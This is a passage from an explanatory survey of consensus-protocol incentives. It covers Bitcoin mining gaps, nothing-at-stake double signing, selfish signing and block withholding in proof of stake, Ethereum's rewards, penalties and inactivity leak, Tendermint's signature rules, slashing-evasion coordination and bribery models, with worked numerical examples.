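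As Kılıç and Akar recount, Carlsten and co-authors discovered the mining gap in a 2016 simulation of Bitcoin without a subsidy, in which miners switched on only when enough fees had accumulated. They also found that miners might leave some fees unclaimed so that the next miner would rather build on their block than replace it. *The Gap Game* (Tsabary and Eyal, 2018) then modeled miners who each choose when to start mining. Gaps didn't form uniformly across miners, and in an extreme scenario the use of mining machines fell by up to 90%.

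Kim and Seo (2026), in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, prove that larger miners start later. If Ines finds a block after one minute, she collects little and the fees start accumulating again from a low level. If she waits, she has a good chance of finding the same block later, when it is worth more. A tiny miner can't count on that, so it starts as soon as the reward covers its electricity. Kim and Seo show that there is no gap exactly when

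starting reward ≥ electricity cost of finding a block + (largest miner's power / everyone else's power) · (fees expected to accumulate while all mine).

By Kılıç and Akar's figures, a block in mid-2026 was worth about 3.13 bitcoin from the start and took about 1.9 bitcoin worth of electricity to mine. If the largest miner had 25% of the mining power, the last term would be a third of 0.0154 bitcoin, or about 0.005. The condition therefore holds easily. Kılıç and Akar also report that Kim and Seo found no deliberate idle periods in Bitcoin data for 2022 and 2023.

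Tsabary and Eyal expected that within a decade Bitcoin's block subsidy would be too small, compared with fees, to prevent mining gaps. That now looks too early, because fees averaged only 0.021 bitcoin a block in mid-2026, less than 1% of the subsidy. When a gap appears depends largely on whether miners can leave. In Kılıç and Akar's main scenario, prices and fees stay at their 2026 levels while the subsidy halves every four years.

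| | First gap | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Miners enter and leave freely | 2056 | 2.4 minutes by 2070 |
| Computing power stays at its 2026 level | 2028 | 5.8 minutes after the 2032 halving |

Free entry delays the gap because revenue has to pay for machines as well as electricity. Miners buy fewer machines as rewards fall, so the puzzle gets easier and each guess earns enough to cover its electricity sooner. This effect is weaker when machines are cheap. If electricity cost ten times as much as equipment, instead of 1.5 times, the gap would appear in 2044. The first row is closer to how miners have behaved recently. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that difficulty fell by 19.9% between November 2025 and late July 2026 as miners shut down and moved their power capacity to AI data centres. But owners keep machines they have already paid for as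 long as revenue covers electricity, so the network could be near the second row for some time after a halving.

The projections depend heavily on fees. If fees grew by 10% a year while the bitcoin price stayed the same, the first gap would come in 2044 even with free entry. *Cap the Gap* (2020) argues that users make the gaps worse, because each can pay a low fee and rely on other people's fees to get miners started.

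A gap can also upset the difficulty rule. If the puzzle becomes slightly too hard, miners wait longer for fees, and blocks arrive much more slowly. The rule then makes the puzzle too easy, miners stop waiting, and blocks arrive too fast. For identical miners whose reward grows steadily, Kim and Seo prove that a difficulty with a gap is unstable if the starting reward is larger than the fees that accumulate in a target round. In their example, the reward starts at 3 and grows by 2 per target round. Miners would wait for 59% of the round if the difficulty settled, but the difficulty keeps swinging. The paper gives the electricity cost as 2, but its results match a cost of 10, and at a cost of 2 nobody would wait.

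### Payments from the electricity grid

Miners switch off in large numbers when electricity becomes expensive, for reasons unrelated to difficulty or fees. FXStreet's *Bitcoin hashrate briefly drops to mid-2025 levels amid US winter storm* (2026) reported that during a January 2026 storm across much of the United States, Bitcoin's computing power fell by more than 40% in two days, to 663 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, and had recovered to about 854 by Monday. Gizmodo's *How Winter Storm Fern Slowed Down the Bitcoin Network* (2026) quoted a statement that users of Luxor, a mining pool, had cut their power consumption by about half because of high electricity prices.

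The 40% figure probably overstates how many machines were off. Observers infer computing power from the speed at which blocks appear, which varies a lot by chance over a day or two. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners are making millions by shutting down* (2026) reported blocks about every 12 minutes for a time. If the difficulty had matched the computing power running before the storm, that would mean about a sixth of that power was missing.

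Some miners also earn money by not using power. According to *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Riot earned $31 million in power credits in the third quarter of 2025, which cut its net electricity cost to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The credits came to about $22,000 for every bitcoin it mined.

An analyst can include such payments by adding them to the payoff for abstaining. A miner should then run its machines only if

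revenue per kilowatt-hour > electricity price + payment for not using the power.

According to Kılıç and Akar's mid-2026 figures, mining earned 8 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner that has bought power at 5 cents makes a profit by mining, but if it can sell that power back for 20 cents during a storm, it earns more by switching off. This comparison leaves out any gain from easier puzzles later, so it applies even to a miner too small to affect the difficulty. The protocol can remove this reason to leave only by paying more than the grid does.

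Timing helps distinguish the reasons for a pause. A miner responding to power prices stops for hours or days, in a region where electricity has become expensive. One exploiting the difficulty rule would stop for a whole period of about two weeks and return when the difficulty fell. A mining gap would last minutes and recur after every block. The January shutdown fits the first pattern, since most of the mining power that left returned within days. The long decline in difficulty during 2026 fits none of the three, because owners who turn their sites into AI data centres don't plan to return for the next period.

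## When signing two conflicting blocks costs nothing

Critics of proof of stake have worried more about validators who sign blocks on both sides of a fork than about those who abstain. Supporters of proof of work call this the nothing-at-stake problem. When the chain forks, a miner has to choose a branch, because each guess counts towards only one. A validator can sign a block on each branch, since a signature takes almost no computing power, and collect the reward whichever branch wins. If every validator does this, both branches grow at the same speed and the fork never ends. An attacker with a small stake could then decide the winner by signing on only one branch.

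Suppose Clara leads a slot during a fork in which one branch has a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%. As before, a block pays 10 coins and a signature costs 2. If she signs only on the more likely branch, she earns 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 coins on average. If she signs on both, she earns 10 − 4 = 6 whichever branch wins. A miner in her position would use every guess on the more likely branch, where a block is worth 7 coins on average instead of 3.

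The calculation assumes that a fork already exists. Karakostas and colleagues instead start with all parties playing honestly and ask whether any party gains by signing a second block.

### When every block arrives

They first consider a synchronous network with one leader per slot and a fixed payment for each block in the final chain. They prove that honest behaviour is then an ε-Nash equilibrium with negligible ε if every party has less than half the stake. If the parties care about profit, the payment for a block must also exceed the cost of a signature.

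Each block arrives before the next leader acts, and the next leader builds on it, so no fork appears. Clara already collects 10 coins for each of her 100 slots. The protocol accepts only one block per slot, so signing a second block in the same slot would cost her 2 coins and earn nothing.

The nothing-at-stake argument is therefore wrong as a claim that rewards alone push validators into double signing. It still describes what happens if something else causes a fork, such as an attacker who doesn't care about rewards or a network that loses messages.

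### When blocks get lost

Suppose the network drops each block with probability 10%, a block pays 100 coins and a signature costs 1. A leader who signs one block earns 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 coins on average. A leader who signs two different blocks for the same slot is paid if at least one arrives. The chance of that is 99%, so this leader earns 99 − 2 = 97 coins on average. A third block would raise the chance to 99.9%, which adds 0.9 coins on average, but its signature costs 1, so the leader earns the most by signing two.

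In general, let *d* be the probability of loss, *R* the reward, λ the cost of a signature and *t* the number of blocks signed per slot. The gain over honest behaviour, for each slot the party leads, is

(*d* − *d*^*t*) · *R* − (*t* − 1) · λ.

Karakostas and colleagues prove that the protocol fails the compliance test for conflicting blocks whenever ε is below this gain multiplied by the number of slots the largest party expects to lead. If that party leads 100 slots, it gains 800 coins. They set *t* to

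ln(λ / (*R* · ln(1/*d*))) / ln(*d*), rounded down,

which is 2 in the example. Rounding down can miss the best choice by one. At a cost of 0.8 per signature the formula still gives two blocks, which earn 97.4, while three earn 97.5. The theorem holds anyway, since the true gain is then slightly larger than the stated one.

Signing a second block is profitable only if *d* · (1 − *d*) · *R* is greater than λ. With a reward *R* of 10 and a cost λ of 2, the loss rate *d* would have to be above about 28%. The result is therefore strongest where signing costs very little compared with the reward, as in most real systems.

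The theorem also assumes that a leader must sign a second block to get a second chance at payment. If the leader could send the same block twice, and the network lost the copies independently, one signature would give a 99% chance of payment and a profit of 98 coins. This is more profitable than signing two blocks, and it breaks no rule. Making blocks easy to resend might therefore work better than punishing leaders who sign two. Operators don't always choose the harmless option, though. On Cardano's 2019 test network, some ran cloned machines that produced conflicting blocks.

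Proof of work doesn't have this problem, because a miner's extra guesses can find blocks that extend the chain rather than compete for the same place in it.

### When two leaders compete

Some protocols, such as a later version of Ouroboros, can pick several leaders for one slot. If messages arrive in random order, a leader can improve the odds that one of its blocks arrives first by sending more of them. Against a rival who sends one block, a leader who sends *t* blocks succeeds with probability *t*/(*t* + 1).

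Suppose a rival appears in 20% of the slots a party leads, and the reward is again 100 and the cost 1. Over 100 slots, one block per slot earns 80 × 100 + 20 × 50 − 100 = 8,900 coins. Three blocks per slot earn 80 × 100 + 20 × 75 − 300 = 9,200. Writing *p* for the probability of a rival, Karakostas and colleagues give the gain per slot as

*p* · *R* · (*t* − 1) / (2 · (*t* + 1)) − (*t* − 1) · λ,

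which is 3 coins here. The network in this theorem loses nothing, so double signing can pay even when every block arrives on time.

The rival has the same incentive. If each leader expects the other to send five blocks, sending five is the best reply, and each wins half the contested slots, the same share as if each had sent one. Over 100 slots each earns 8,500 coins, 400 less than if both had been honest, and the network carries five times as many blocks. A tie-breaking rule based on something the leader can't change, such as a number drawn in the lottery for the slot, would remove the reason to send extras.

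### Selfish signing

A validator can also gain from a fork without signing two blocks for the same place in the chain. Karakostas and colleagues call one such strategy selfish signing. It works only if the protocol announces the leaders in advance.

Suppose other parties lead slots 1 and 2, and Clara leads slots 3, 4 and 5. The rules require her to build on the block from slot 2, but she attaches her first block to the one before slot 1 and adds her other two on top. Nobody else can add a block during her three slots, so her branch has three blocks against two, and everyone switches to it. She still gets three blocks and signs three times, as she would have by following the rules. But the chain now contains three blocks from those five slots instead of five, so her share rises from 60% to 100%.

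A party that cares about coins is indifferent between signing two conflicting blocks and being honest, but one that cares about relative profit does strictly better by signing both, and the schedule removes any risk. Karakostas and colleagues prove that a single-leader protocol with pay per block then passes the test for conflicting blocks at every ε and fails the test for selfish signing. The proof requires no minimum stake. Their formula gives a lower limit on the gain, shown here for a reward of 10 and a cost of 2.

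| Stake | Other parties' blocks discarded, as a share of all blocks | Relative profit if honest | Relative profit with selfish signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 8.06% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 35.3% |

A small holder gains very little, because it rarely leads two slots in a row. A rule against double signing wouldn't penalize the strategy.

### Withholding blocks

If leaders learn about each slot only when it arrives, Clara can't know in slot 3 that she will also lead slots 4 and 5. She can still keep a block secret and hope to lead again soon, as in Eyal and Sirer's selfish mining. Ferreira and Weinberg's *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness* (2021) studies how well this works in proof of stake. In its model, a perfect outside source of randomness picks one party per round, in proportion to stake. The chosen party may publish only one block for that round,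 which models a slashing rule strong enough to stop double signing. One party wants to maximise its long-run share of the blocks in the longest chain, and everyone else is honest and follows that chain.

The only difference from mining is when the party chooses a block's predecessor. A miner has to choose before finding the block, because the puzzle covers the block's contents, whereas a validator can wait until it publishes the block.

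The example lasts six rounds. Clara leads rounds 1, 4 and 5, and the others lead rounds 2, 3 and 6. She keeps block 1 secret, but the others then publish blocks 2 and 3. A selfish miner would now give up on block 1 because the public chain is ahead by one. The miner would build on block 3 in round 4 and end up with two of the four blocks in the chain after round 6. As a validator, Clara can keep block 4 secret without deciding which block it extends. When she also leads round 5, she publishes blocks 1, 4 and 5 as a single branch, longer than the branch with blocks 2 and 3. Block 6 then goes on top, giving her three of the four blocks. If somebody else had led round 5, she would have dropped block 1 and kept block 4 for another attempt.

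The paper calls this nothing-at-stake selfish mining. The table gives the long-run share of blocks that each strategy earns, calculated from the strategy's steps. An honest party's share equals its stake.

| Stake | Ordinary selfish mining | Nothing-at-stake selfish mining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| 33% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 49.0% |

The new strategy beats honesty from about 32.5% of the stake; Ferreira and Weinberg's conference version put the figure at 32.8%. For proof of work, earlier research put the threshold for the best possible strategy at about 32.9%. Ferreira and Weinberg also prove that no strategy beats honesty for a party with less than about 30.8% of the stake. It is unknown whether any strategy does so between 30.8% and 32.5%. The freedom to choose a predecessor late therefore lowers the threshold by at most about two percentage points compared with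 proof of work.

The source of randomness matters far more. They recount earlier work showing that if the protocol draws its random numbers from the chain, honest behaviour is never an equilibrium, however small the parties are, because a party can partly predict which blocks will let it lead again. This is consistent with selfish signing, where a party of any size can gain by knowing the schedule.

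Proof of stake has no difficulty rule, so a larger share of the blocks doesn't directly bring a party more coins. A party that withholds blocks usually loses some of them, so at first it earns fewer coins than it would by being honest. Ferreira and Weinberg argue that its share of the blocks still determines how many slots it will lead later, because rewards become stake. In their simulation, a party that starts with 32.8% of the coins and uses the withholding strategy keeps increasing its share. But the simulation runs for a million rounds and starts with only 100,000 coins. The strategy would take much longer to become profitable in a system whose coin supply grows by a few per cent a year.

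Slashing can't easily punish a party for deliberately publishing a late block or choosing an odd predecessor, because an honest party with a slow connection might do the same. Signing two blocks for the same round, however, proves that the party cheated.

### Ethereum's fork-choice rule

At each fork, Ethereum validators follow the branch with the most votes, so a long secret branch wouldn't win without votes. In *Incentive Compatibility of Ethereum’s PoS Consensus Protocol*, Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni asked whether a proposer could still profit by replacing someone else's block. A proposer earns transaction fees and a payment for the votes it includes, equal to a seventh of what the voters earn for them. If its block replaces an earlier one, it can collect that block's fees and votes as well as its own.

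The opportunity comes from a rule called the proposer boost, which Ethereum added to stop a different attack. A block that arrives early in its slot temporarily counts as having extra votes equal to 40% of the slot's voters. If a slot has 100 voters, a proposer can therefore displace a branch that leads by 40 votes or fewer.

When the network is working, the previous block has all 100 votes and the boost isn't enough to displace it. Pavloff and colleagues prove that following the rule is then a Nash equilibrium. But if an outage has just ended and the last block has only 30 votes, the next proposer can ignore it and build on the block before. The new block starts with 40 artificial votes against 30, so honest voters support it, and it ends the slot with 100 real votes. The following proposer faces a lead of 70, which is too large for the boost to overcome.

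At the current boost, exactly one proposer deviates after an outage if the votes are close enough. The protocol is eventually incentive-compatible, meaning that in every equilibrium there is a round after which everyone follows the rule. With a boost of 50% or more, several proposers in a row could push out each other's blocks if all voters were honest. Voters who also maximise their rewards would prevent this. They earn the full reward only if they vote for the block that the next proposer builds on, and at most 20/27 of it otherwise. Because they would expect the next proposer to return to the original branch, they would refuse to support the first deviation, so no proposer would attempt it.

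Validators' utility here is their reward in ether, and whether they deviate depends on missing votes instead of a party's stake. The model has no running costs, and validators can't stay silent. Pavloff and colleagues also exclude collusion between proposers and voters, so the result doesn't cover one operator who runs many validators.

### How slashing is meant to help

The strongest reason to sign conflicting blocks is the chance to spend the same coins twice, which a group of validators can do if it makes two conflicting blocks final. This gain comes from outside the protocol's rewards. *Too Late to Slash* gives the usual argument for why slashing prevents the attack. A validator can't carry it out alone and doesn't know who else would join. Without slashing, it can sign two conflicting blocks and wait to see whether others follow, without losing any money. With slashing, the two signatures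 are public evidence against it, and it loses its deposit if too few others join.

Suppose a validator has deposited 32 ether and would gain 1 ether from a successful attack. If it has to sign first, it risks 32 ether to win 1, so it should try only if the chance of success is above 32/33, or about 97%. A smaller gain would require a higher chance.

The paper then describes a way to find partners without signing any conflicting blocks. It relies on a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain itself:

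1. Before a deadline, each willing validator registers by signing a statement of intent.
2. The contract adds up the registered validators' voting power. If it is too low, the plan ends. Nobody has signed conflicting blocks, so there is nothing to punish.
3. If it is high enough, the registered validators sign both blocks. They also keep every slashing transaction out of the ledger and request their deposits back.
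4. They continue until all the deposits are out of reach.

The paper calls the required voting power the monopoly threshold, the smallest share that lets a group both finalize two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. If a block needs two-thirds of the votes, 67 of 100 validators with equal voting power are enough, because they can form both quorums by themselves. A slashing penalty is a transaction that takes effect only in a final block, so the attackers can avoid punishment by keeping it out of the ledger.

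In the model, some validators always follow the protocol and the rest maximise their gain. No validator knows which type the others are. A validator earns a fixed amount if the attack succeeds with it on the list, and loses its whole deposit if it is slashed or can't withdraw in time. The paper proves that registering and following the plan is a Nash equilibrium regardless of how many validators are willing. If too few are willing, they earn nothing. Otherwise they earn the full gain, and nobody is slashed in either case. The proof holds for any positive gain, however large the deposits.

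Honest behaviour can also be an equilibrium in this game, because a validator gains nothing by registering if nobody else does. A compliance test would therefore pass this protocol and miss the attack. But registering costs nothing in the model, and a validator who registers might profit.

### Rewards for informers and rules against plotting

A designer could respond by paying validators to report each other. In the paper, the attackers counter this with a second deposit, which each participant pays into the contract and loses if any member of the group is slashed. This keeps the group together if each deposit is at least as large as the total its owner could earn by reporting everyone else. With 100 validators and a reward of 1 ether for each one reported, every participant would have to lock up 99 ether, about three times the 32 it has already staked. The model ignores the cost of locking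 up this money, so it understates the cost of the attack.

A stricter rule might punish registration itself. In the paper's last version, validators register through anonymous accounts that nobody can link to their owners. As long as the protocol never punishes honest validators, it can't punish the registered ones either. One validator could open many accounts to make the group look larger, so each account requires a deposit, and a validator can recover only one. The deposit must be at least twice the gain from the attack. This version assumes that all validators have equal weight.

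### How far the result reaches

The paper presents its construction as idealised. Two-thirds of the voting power is more than an attacker needs to break a chain's safety when the network is unreliable. The proofs also assume that the group's transactions and withdrawals go through on time and that nobody pays transaction fees.

The model leaves out the effect on the coin's price. If the gain is 0.1 ether and the deposit is 32, a fall of about 0.3% in the price would wipe out the profit. The prospect of this fall would mainly deter a validator whose registration decides whether the group reaches the threshold. If 80 validators have registered and 67 are enough, one that drops out gives up its 0.1 ether without preventing the attack or the fall in price.

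The model also covers only penalties the protocol applies automatically. People could agree outside the protocol to abandon the attackers' version of the ledger and continue from one without the attackers' coins. *Too Late to Slash* suggests that this may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. Automatic slashing still punishes careless operators and deters validators who can't assemble a group large enough for the attack.

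### The first signature and the second

A party abstains if its first signature in a slot isn't worth the cost, and double signs if a second signature is worth the cost. The table gives the average value of each signature, after costs, for a reward of 100 coins and a cost of 1.

| Rewards and network | First signature | Second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per block, reliable network | +99 | −1 |
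| Pay per block, 10% of blocks lost | +89 | +8 |
| Pay per block, rival leader in 20% of slots | +89 | +2.3 |
| Stake-only pay | −1 | −1 |

Karakostas and colleagues prove the last row's result for a single-leader protocol on a reliable network. For parties who care about profit, the protocol passes the test for conflicting blocks at every ε. By the earlier argument about stake-only rewards, it fails the test for abstaining unless ε is at least roughly the largest holder's cost of signing. Both results hold because pay doesn't depend on signatures, so signing one block or two only adds to a party's costs.

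An analyst who tested this protocol only for nothing-at-stake behaviour would therefore approve it, even though its validators would do better to switch off. Slashing for double signing doesn't fix this, because it lowers the value of the second signature but leaves the value of the first at −1. Paying for blocks makes the first signature worthwhile, but on an unreliable network, or with several leaders per slot, it also makes the second worthwhile.

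## Setting rewards and penalties so that taking part pays

Under stake-only rewards, a holder earns the same amount whether or not they take part in consensus. A designer can fix this by tying part of the reward to work that appears on the ledger, as Algorand eventually did, and by fining registered parties whose work is missing.

### How much pay has to depend on work

Suppose a holder is due *W* a year for perfect attendance. A fraction φ of this depends on recorded work, and the rest arrives either way. A holder that registers and stays away all year also pays a penalty *F*. Running a node costs *K*. A holder that works ends the year with *W* − *K*, and one that stays away ends it with (1 − φ) · *W* − *F*. Working is better when

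φ · *W* + *F* > *K*.

The condition leaves out the chance that the holder's vote decides the outcome, which is tiny for most holders. The 0.1% holder from the $100 million system is due $100,000 and pays $2,160 for a node. Without a penalty, taking part pays only if more than 2.16% of the holder's reward depends on doing the work. For a holder with 1% of the stake, the threshold is 0.216%.

Honest nodes sometimes fail. If a node works for only a fraction *u* of the year, the left side becomes *u* · (φ · *W* + *F*), so a 0.1% holder that works 95% of the year needs about 2.27%. If operators also have to reserve capacity before a lottery picks the voters, the performance pay has to cover that cost too, as in Zhang's model.

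Performance pay can't make running a node profitable for a holder that is due less than the node costs. A node costs $2,160 a year, so a holder with 0.001% of the stake, which is due $1,000, would lose $1,160 by running one even if all its pay depended on performance. A penalty above $1,160 for staying away would make running a node the smaller loss, but the holder would still lose 5.8% a year on its roughly $20,000 in coins and would do better to sell them. A node pays for itself only for holders with more than about $43,200 in coins.

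If running a node cost $480 a year, as it does for the home Ethereum validator, the small holder would keep $520 of the $1,000 reward. Holders can also share a node by assigning their participation rights to delegates or pools, as Karakostas and colleagues note for EOS, Polkadot and Cardano. Forty-four holders who are due $1,000 each would pay about $49 apiece for one node. The performance condition then applies to the operator. An operator who keeps a tenth of the pool's $44,000 earns $4,400, and at least 49% of that fee has to depend on performance to outweigh the cost of the node, unless holders notice a silent operator and move their coins.

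Ethereum sets a minimum stake of 32 ether. By Coin Bureau's figures, a home validator's $480 in costs equals the reward on about 7.8 ether, so the minimum is roughly four times the break-even point. *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulates lowering the minimum to 30 ether, which raised the number of active validators by 5.9% but the total stake by only 0.1%. The model includes costs that grow with stake but no fixed cost of running a node, so the simulation shows who could afford the smaller deposit but not who would find a node worth running.

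Ethereum's rewards also depend on how much ether is staked. Zhang and Wang explain that total rewards grow with the square root of the total stake, so the reward per staked ether halves when the stake quadruples. If many holders leave, those who remain earn more per ether, which gives others a reason to come back.

### Ethereum's rewards and penalties

Ethereum's protocol pays validators only for recorded work, so φ is 1, and it also imposes penalties. In every epoch, it computes a base reward for each validator in proportion to its stake and divides that reward into 64 parts.

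| Duty | Reward, in parts of 64 | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for the target, the checkpoint that the vote supports | 26 | 26 |
| Voting for the source, the earlier checkpoint it links to | 14 | 14 |
| Voting for the head, the newest block | 14 | none |
| Proposing blocks that include other validators' votes | 8 | none |
| Serving on the sync committee, which signs blocks for lightweight software | 2 | 2 |

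The last two duties come up rarely, so the table gives their average value. A validator casts the three votes in one message, and together they make up 54 of the 64 parts, or 84.375%. HashKey Cloud's *A comprehensive study of Ethereum Cryptoeconomics Consensus Layer Rewards and Penalties* (2024) gives the same share. According to *Beyond the Basics*, a guide by the staking company Figment, the head vote earns its reward only if it arrives within one slot. The source vote has about five slots, and the target vote has until the end of the next epoch. The protocol doesn't penalize a late head vote, since somebody else's slow block can easily cause one.

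A validator that stays away all year gives up all 64 parts of the reward and pays a penalty of 42 more, so *F* is about 0.66 · *W*. For the home validator, *W* is $1,963, so working leaves it about $3,250 better off than staying away, before counting the $180 it would save by switching off.

HashKey Cloud puts the break-even attendance at about 42.86%. This matches the table if we leave out block proposal rewards, since 42/(56 + 42) is 42.86%. Including those rewards lowers it to 39.6%. Adding the home validator's $480 in costs raises it to about 54%, so a home validator can be offline almost half the time and still cover its costs.

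Each validator's income also depends on how the others vote, because the protocol multiplies the reward for each vote by the share of the stake that cast the same vote. It doesn't scale the penalties this way. If only 70% of the stake votes, those who vote earn 37.8 parts instead of 54, and absent validators still pay 40. A validator that knocks its rivals offline therefore also reduces its own income.

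Analysts should check which version of the rules a source describes. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* describes a reward that halves if a vote arrives one slot late, a rule the Altair upgrade replaced in 2021. HashKey Cloud warns that many sources still use the old accounting.

### The inactivity leak

The normal penalties are small because one absence hardly matters. Once blocks stop becoming final and the inactivity leak starts, voters earn nothing for their votes, but those who miss votes still pay the normal penalties. According to eth2book, each validator also has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 when it misses a target vote and falls by 1 when it casts a correct one. During the leak, a validator that misses a target vote loses

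stake · score / (4 · 2^24)

in that epoch. An absent validator's score grows steadily, so its total loss grows roughly with the square of the time it is away. After *t* epochs it has about exp(−*t*² / 2^25) of its stake left. That is 99.85% after a day, 93% after a week and 60.7% after 18.2 days, the figure in eth2book.

In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 units of stake were offline and had to shrink to 30 before the online stake made up two-thirds of the total. At this rate, the reduction takes about 14 days. An offline validator that starts with 32 ether loses about 8 ether, compared with about 0.02 ether in normal penalties over the same period.

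Rewards alone couldn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody votes because a single vote can't complete a quorum. The leak also helps with this problem. A validator that votes while everyone else is away keeps its stake as the others lose theirs, so its share grows until its vote can complete a quorum.

Ethereum's designers introduced the leak at reduced strength in case the new software failed. At first, the leak took about 36 days to reduce an absent validator's stake to 60.7%. Altair shortened this to about 32 days, and the next upgrade, described in Ethereum's *Bellatrix* specification, set the final value, which is still in use.

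The scores protect people who are trying to take part. eth2book quotes an example from Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, of how the original rule worked. If absent validators lost 40% of their balance, a validator that completed 90% of its duties would lose 4%, which he called arguably unfair. Under the new rule, a validator's score doesn't build up if it misses fewer than one vote in five, so the one in Buterin's example loses practically nothing. A validator that misses 30% of its votes loses about 2% of its balance in 18 days, compared with 39% for one that is always absent.

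### Tendermint's attendance record

*SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) describes how Tendermint rewards validators for signing blocks. Each block lists the signatures that committed the previous block. In the original design, the validators on that list share the previous block's transaction fees in proportion to their voting power, and absent validators get none.

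The proposer of the next block decides which signatures to include, as long as they represent more than two-thirds of the voting power. Only validators whose signatures are included share the fees, so the proposer has a reason to leave some out. With 100 equal validators, each gets 1% of the fees if the proposer includes every signature. If it includes only 67, those validators each get about 1.5%, and the other 33 get nothing even though they voted on time. In Ethereum, by contrast, a proposer is paid for each vote it includes, and nobody's share grows when a vote is missing.

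Signatures from honest validators can also arrive late. Tendermint makes validators wait briefly after each block to collect them, which slows the chain. A designer who ties pay to signing therefore has to choose between a faster chain and a more complete record of who signed.

Tendermint also discourages absence by removing validators. In the original design, a validator that misses too many blocks in a row loses its place on the list and may have to pay a small fine. Cosmos SDK, a toolkit that many Tendermint-based chains use, instead counts signatures over a sliding window of recent blocks. If a validator signs too few of them, the system removes it for at least a set period and can take part of its stake. This stops a validator from resetting the count by signing one block just before the limit, as it could under the original rule, but still allows some absence. If the minimum were half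 of the window and pay didn't depend on signing, a validator could skip almost half of its votes without penalty.

Removing a silent validator also helps the remaining ones, because the chain then needs fewer votes to continue. The inactivity leak lowers this requirement gradually and only in an emergency, while Tendermint's rule can lower it in normal times. But if more than a third of the voting power goes offline at once, Tendermint can't commit the blocks that would remove the missing validators.

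### What penalties cost honest operators

A holder that is free to stay off the list compares the whole package with zero. If all pay depends on work, taking part is worthwhile only when

*u* · *W* − (1 − *u*) · *F* − *K* > 0.

A larger penalty makes it harder to ensure that taking part pays, because even an honest node is sometimes offline. With 90% attendance, the home validator nets about $1,158 a year under Ethereum's rules and would net $1,287 without the penalties. When all pay depends on work, penalties aren't needed to make working better than silence, since a silent party already earns nothing. Their main use is to remove silent parties from the list, because leaving them on it makes a quorum harder to reach.

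Absence penalties encourage operators to keep a backup machine, but a backup can lead to accidental double signatures, for which operators are slashed. Whether a backup is worth having depends on the size of the slashing fine.

Suppose a home validator is offline 1% of the time. By the figures above, this costs it about 0.015 ether, or $33, a year. If the protocol slashes the validator, it imposes an immediate fine. According to eth2book, it then also treats the validator as absent for 8,192 epochs, or 36 days, which costs another 0.145 ether. Bellatrix set the immediate fine at 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ether. The Pectra upgrade in 2025 cut it to 1/4,096, or about 0.008 ether.

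Under the old fine, even a free backup that prevented every outage was worthwhile only if the chance of an accidental double signature was below about 1.3% a year; under the new fine, the limit is about 9.5%. Both limits assume that few other validators are slashed at the same time, because Ethereum adds a penalty that grows with the total slashed. An operator that runs thousands of validators on one faulty setup could lose much more.

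Karakostas and colleagues note that a larger deposit deters attackers with a larger potential profit but excludes small parties that can't afford it. Cardano avoids this by withholding new coins from absent parties instead of taking deposits, which dilutes the absent parties' share of the supply. If the supply grows by 5%, an absent holder's 0.1% share shrinks to about 0.095%. In the 2024 bribery paper, Karakostas and colleagues point out that dilution also lowers the value of coins held by ordinary users who never intended to run a node.

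### Outside money and the coin price

So far all the money has come from the protocol. If somebody also pays a party *b* to stay away, the condition for working becomes

φ · *W* + *F* + (loss from a lower coin price) > *K* + *b*.

For a small holder the price term is close to zero. In the 2022 paper, Karakostas and colleagues calculate more precisely how far a fall in price deters a party from signing conflicting blocks. Let ρ be the coins it expects to earn by being honest, *x* their price if it is honest and *x*′ the price after the attack. Without deposits, the attack gains

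*b* − ρ · (*x* − *x*′).

If a double signer instead forfeits its rewards and a deposit of *g* coins, the gain is

*b* − (ρ + *g*) · *x*.

The protocol passes the test for conflicting blocks when ε is at least the largest such gain, or zero if every gain is negative (up to a negligible amount in the case with deposits). Suppose a party expects to earn 1,000 coins at $10 each and could make $50,000 from an attack that lowers the price to $8. Without a deposit, it gains $48,000 by attacking. Even if the coin became worthless, it would gain $40,000. A deposit of 4,000 coins would remove that profit. Karakostas and colleagues report that in many past attacks the outside gain would have exceeded the lost rewards even if the price had fallen to zero. They conclude that the market's reaction alone is usually too weak to deter attacks.

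The same paper connects deposits to attendance. A payee waits for *k* blocks before accepting a payment of value *v*. To reverse it, an attacker secretly builds a chain of *k* blocks. Only blocks that conflict with published ones prove an offence, so the attacker can fill slots that appear empty without leaving evidence. If a fraction *s* of the slots has blocks, and each proven offence costs the attacker a deposit *d* and a reward *R*, the payee needs

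*k* > *v* / [((2*s* − 1)/*s*) · (*d* + *R*)].

For a payment of $100,000 and a loss of $1,000 per offence, the wait depends on attendance as follows.

| Slots with a block | Blocks the payee must wait for |
|---|---|
| 100% | just over 100 |
| 90% | 113 |
| 75% | just over 150 |
| 60% | just over 300 |

Abstaining therefore weakens slashing even when the absent parties never attack. The calculation requires more than half of the slots to have blocks, and it covers one payment at a time, although a single fork can reverse several.

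### Bribes that depend on behaviour or on success

Karakostas and colleagues (2024) study a briber who pays parties to break a rule. If parties with at least a fraction α of the power break the rule, the attack succeeds and the coin price falls. They compare guided bribes, which a party receives for breaking the rule, with effective bribes, which it receives only if the attack succeeds.

Suppose 100 holders each have coins and rewards worth $21 million. A successful attack needs 34 of them and would lower the price by 10%, so each holder would lose $2.1 million. A briber offers each holder $10,000 for signing two conflicting blocks, whether or not the attack succeeds. Whether one holder, Ivan, should accept depends on how many of the others do.

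| Others who accept | Effect if Ivan accepts too |
|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | he gains $10,000 and the attack fails |
| 33 | he gains $10,000 but loses $2.1 million, because the attack succeeds |
| 34 to 99 | he gains $10,000 and the price falls anyway |

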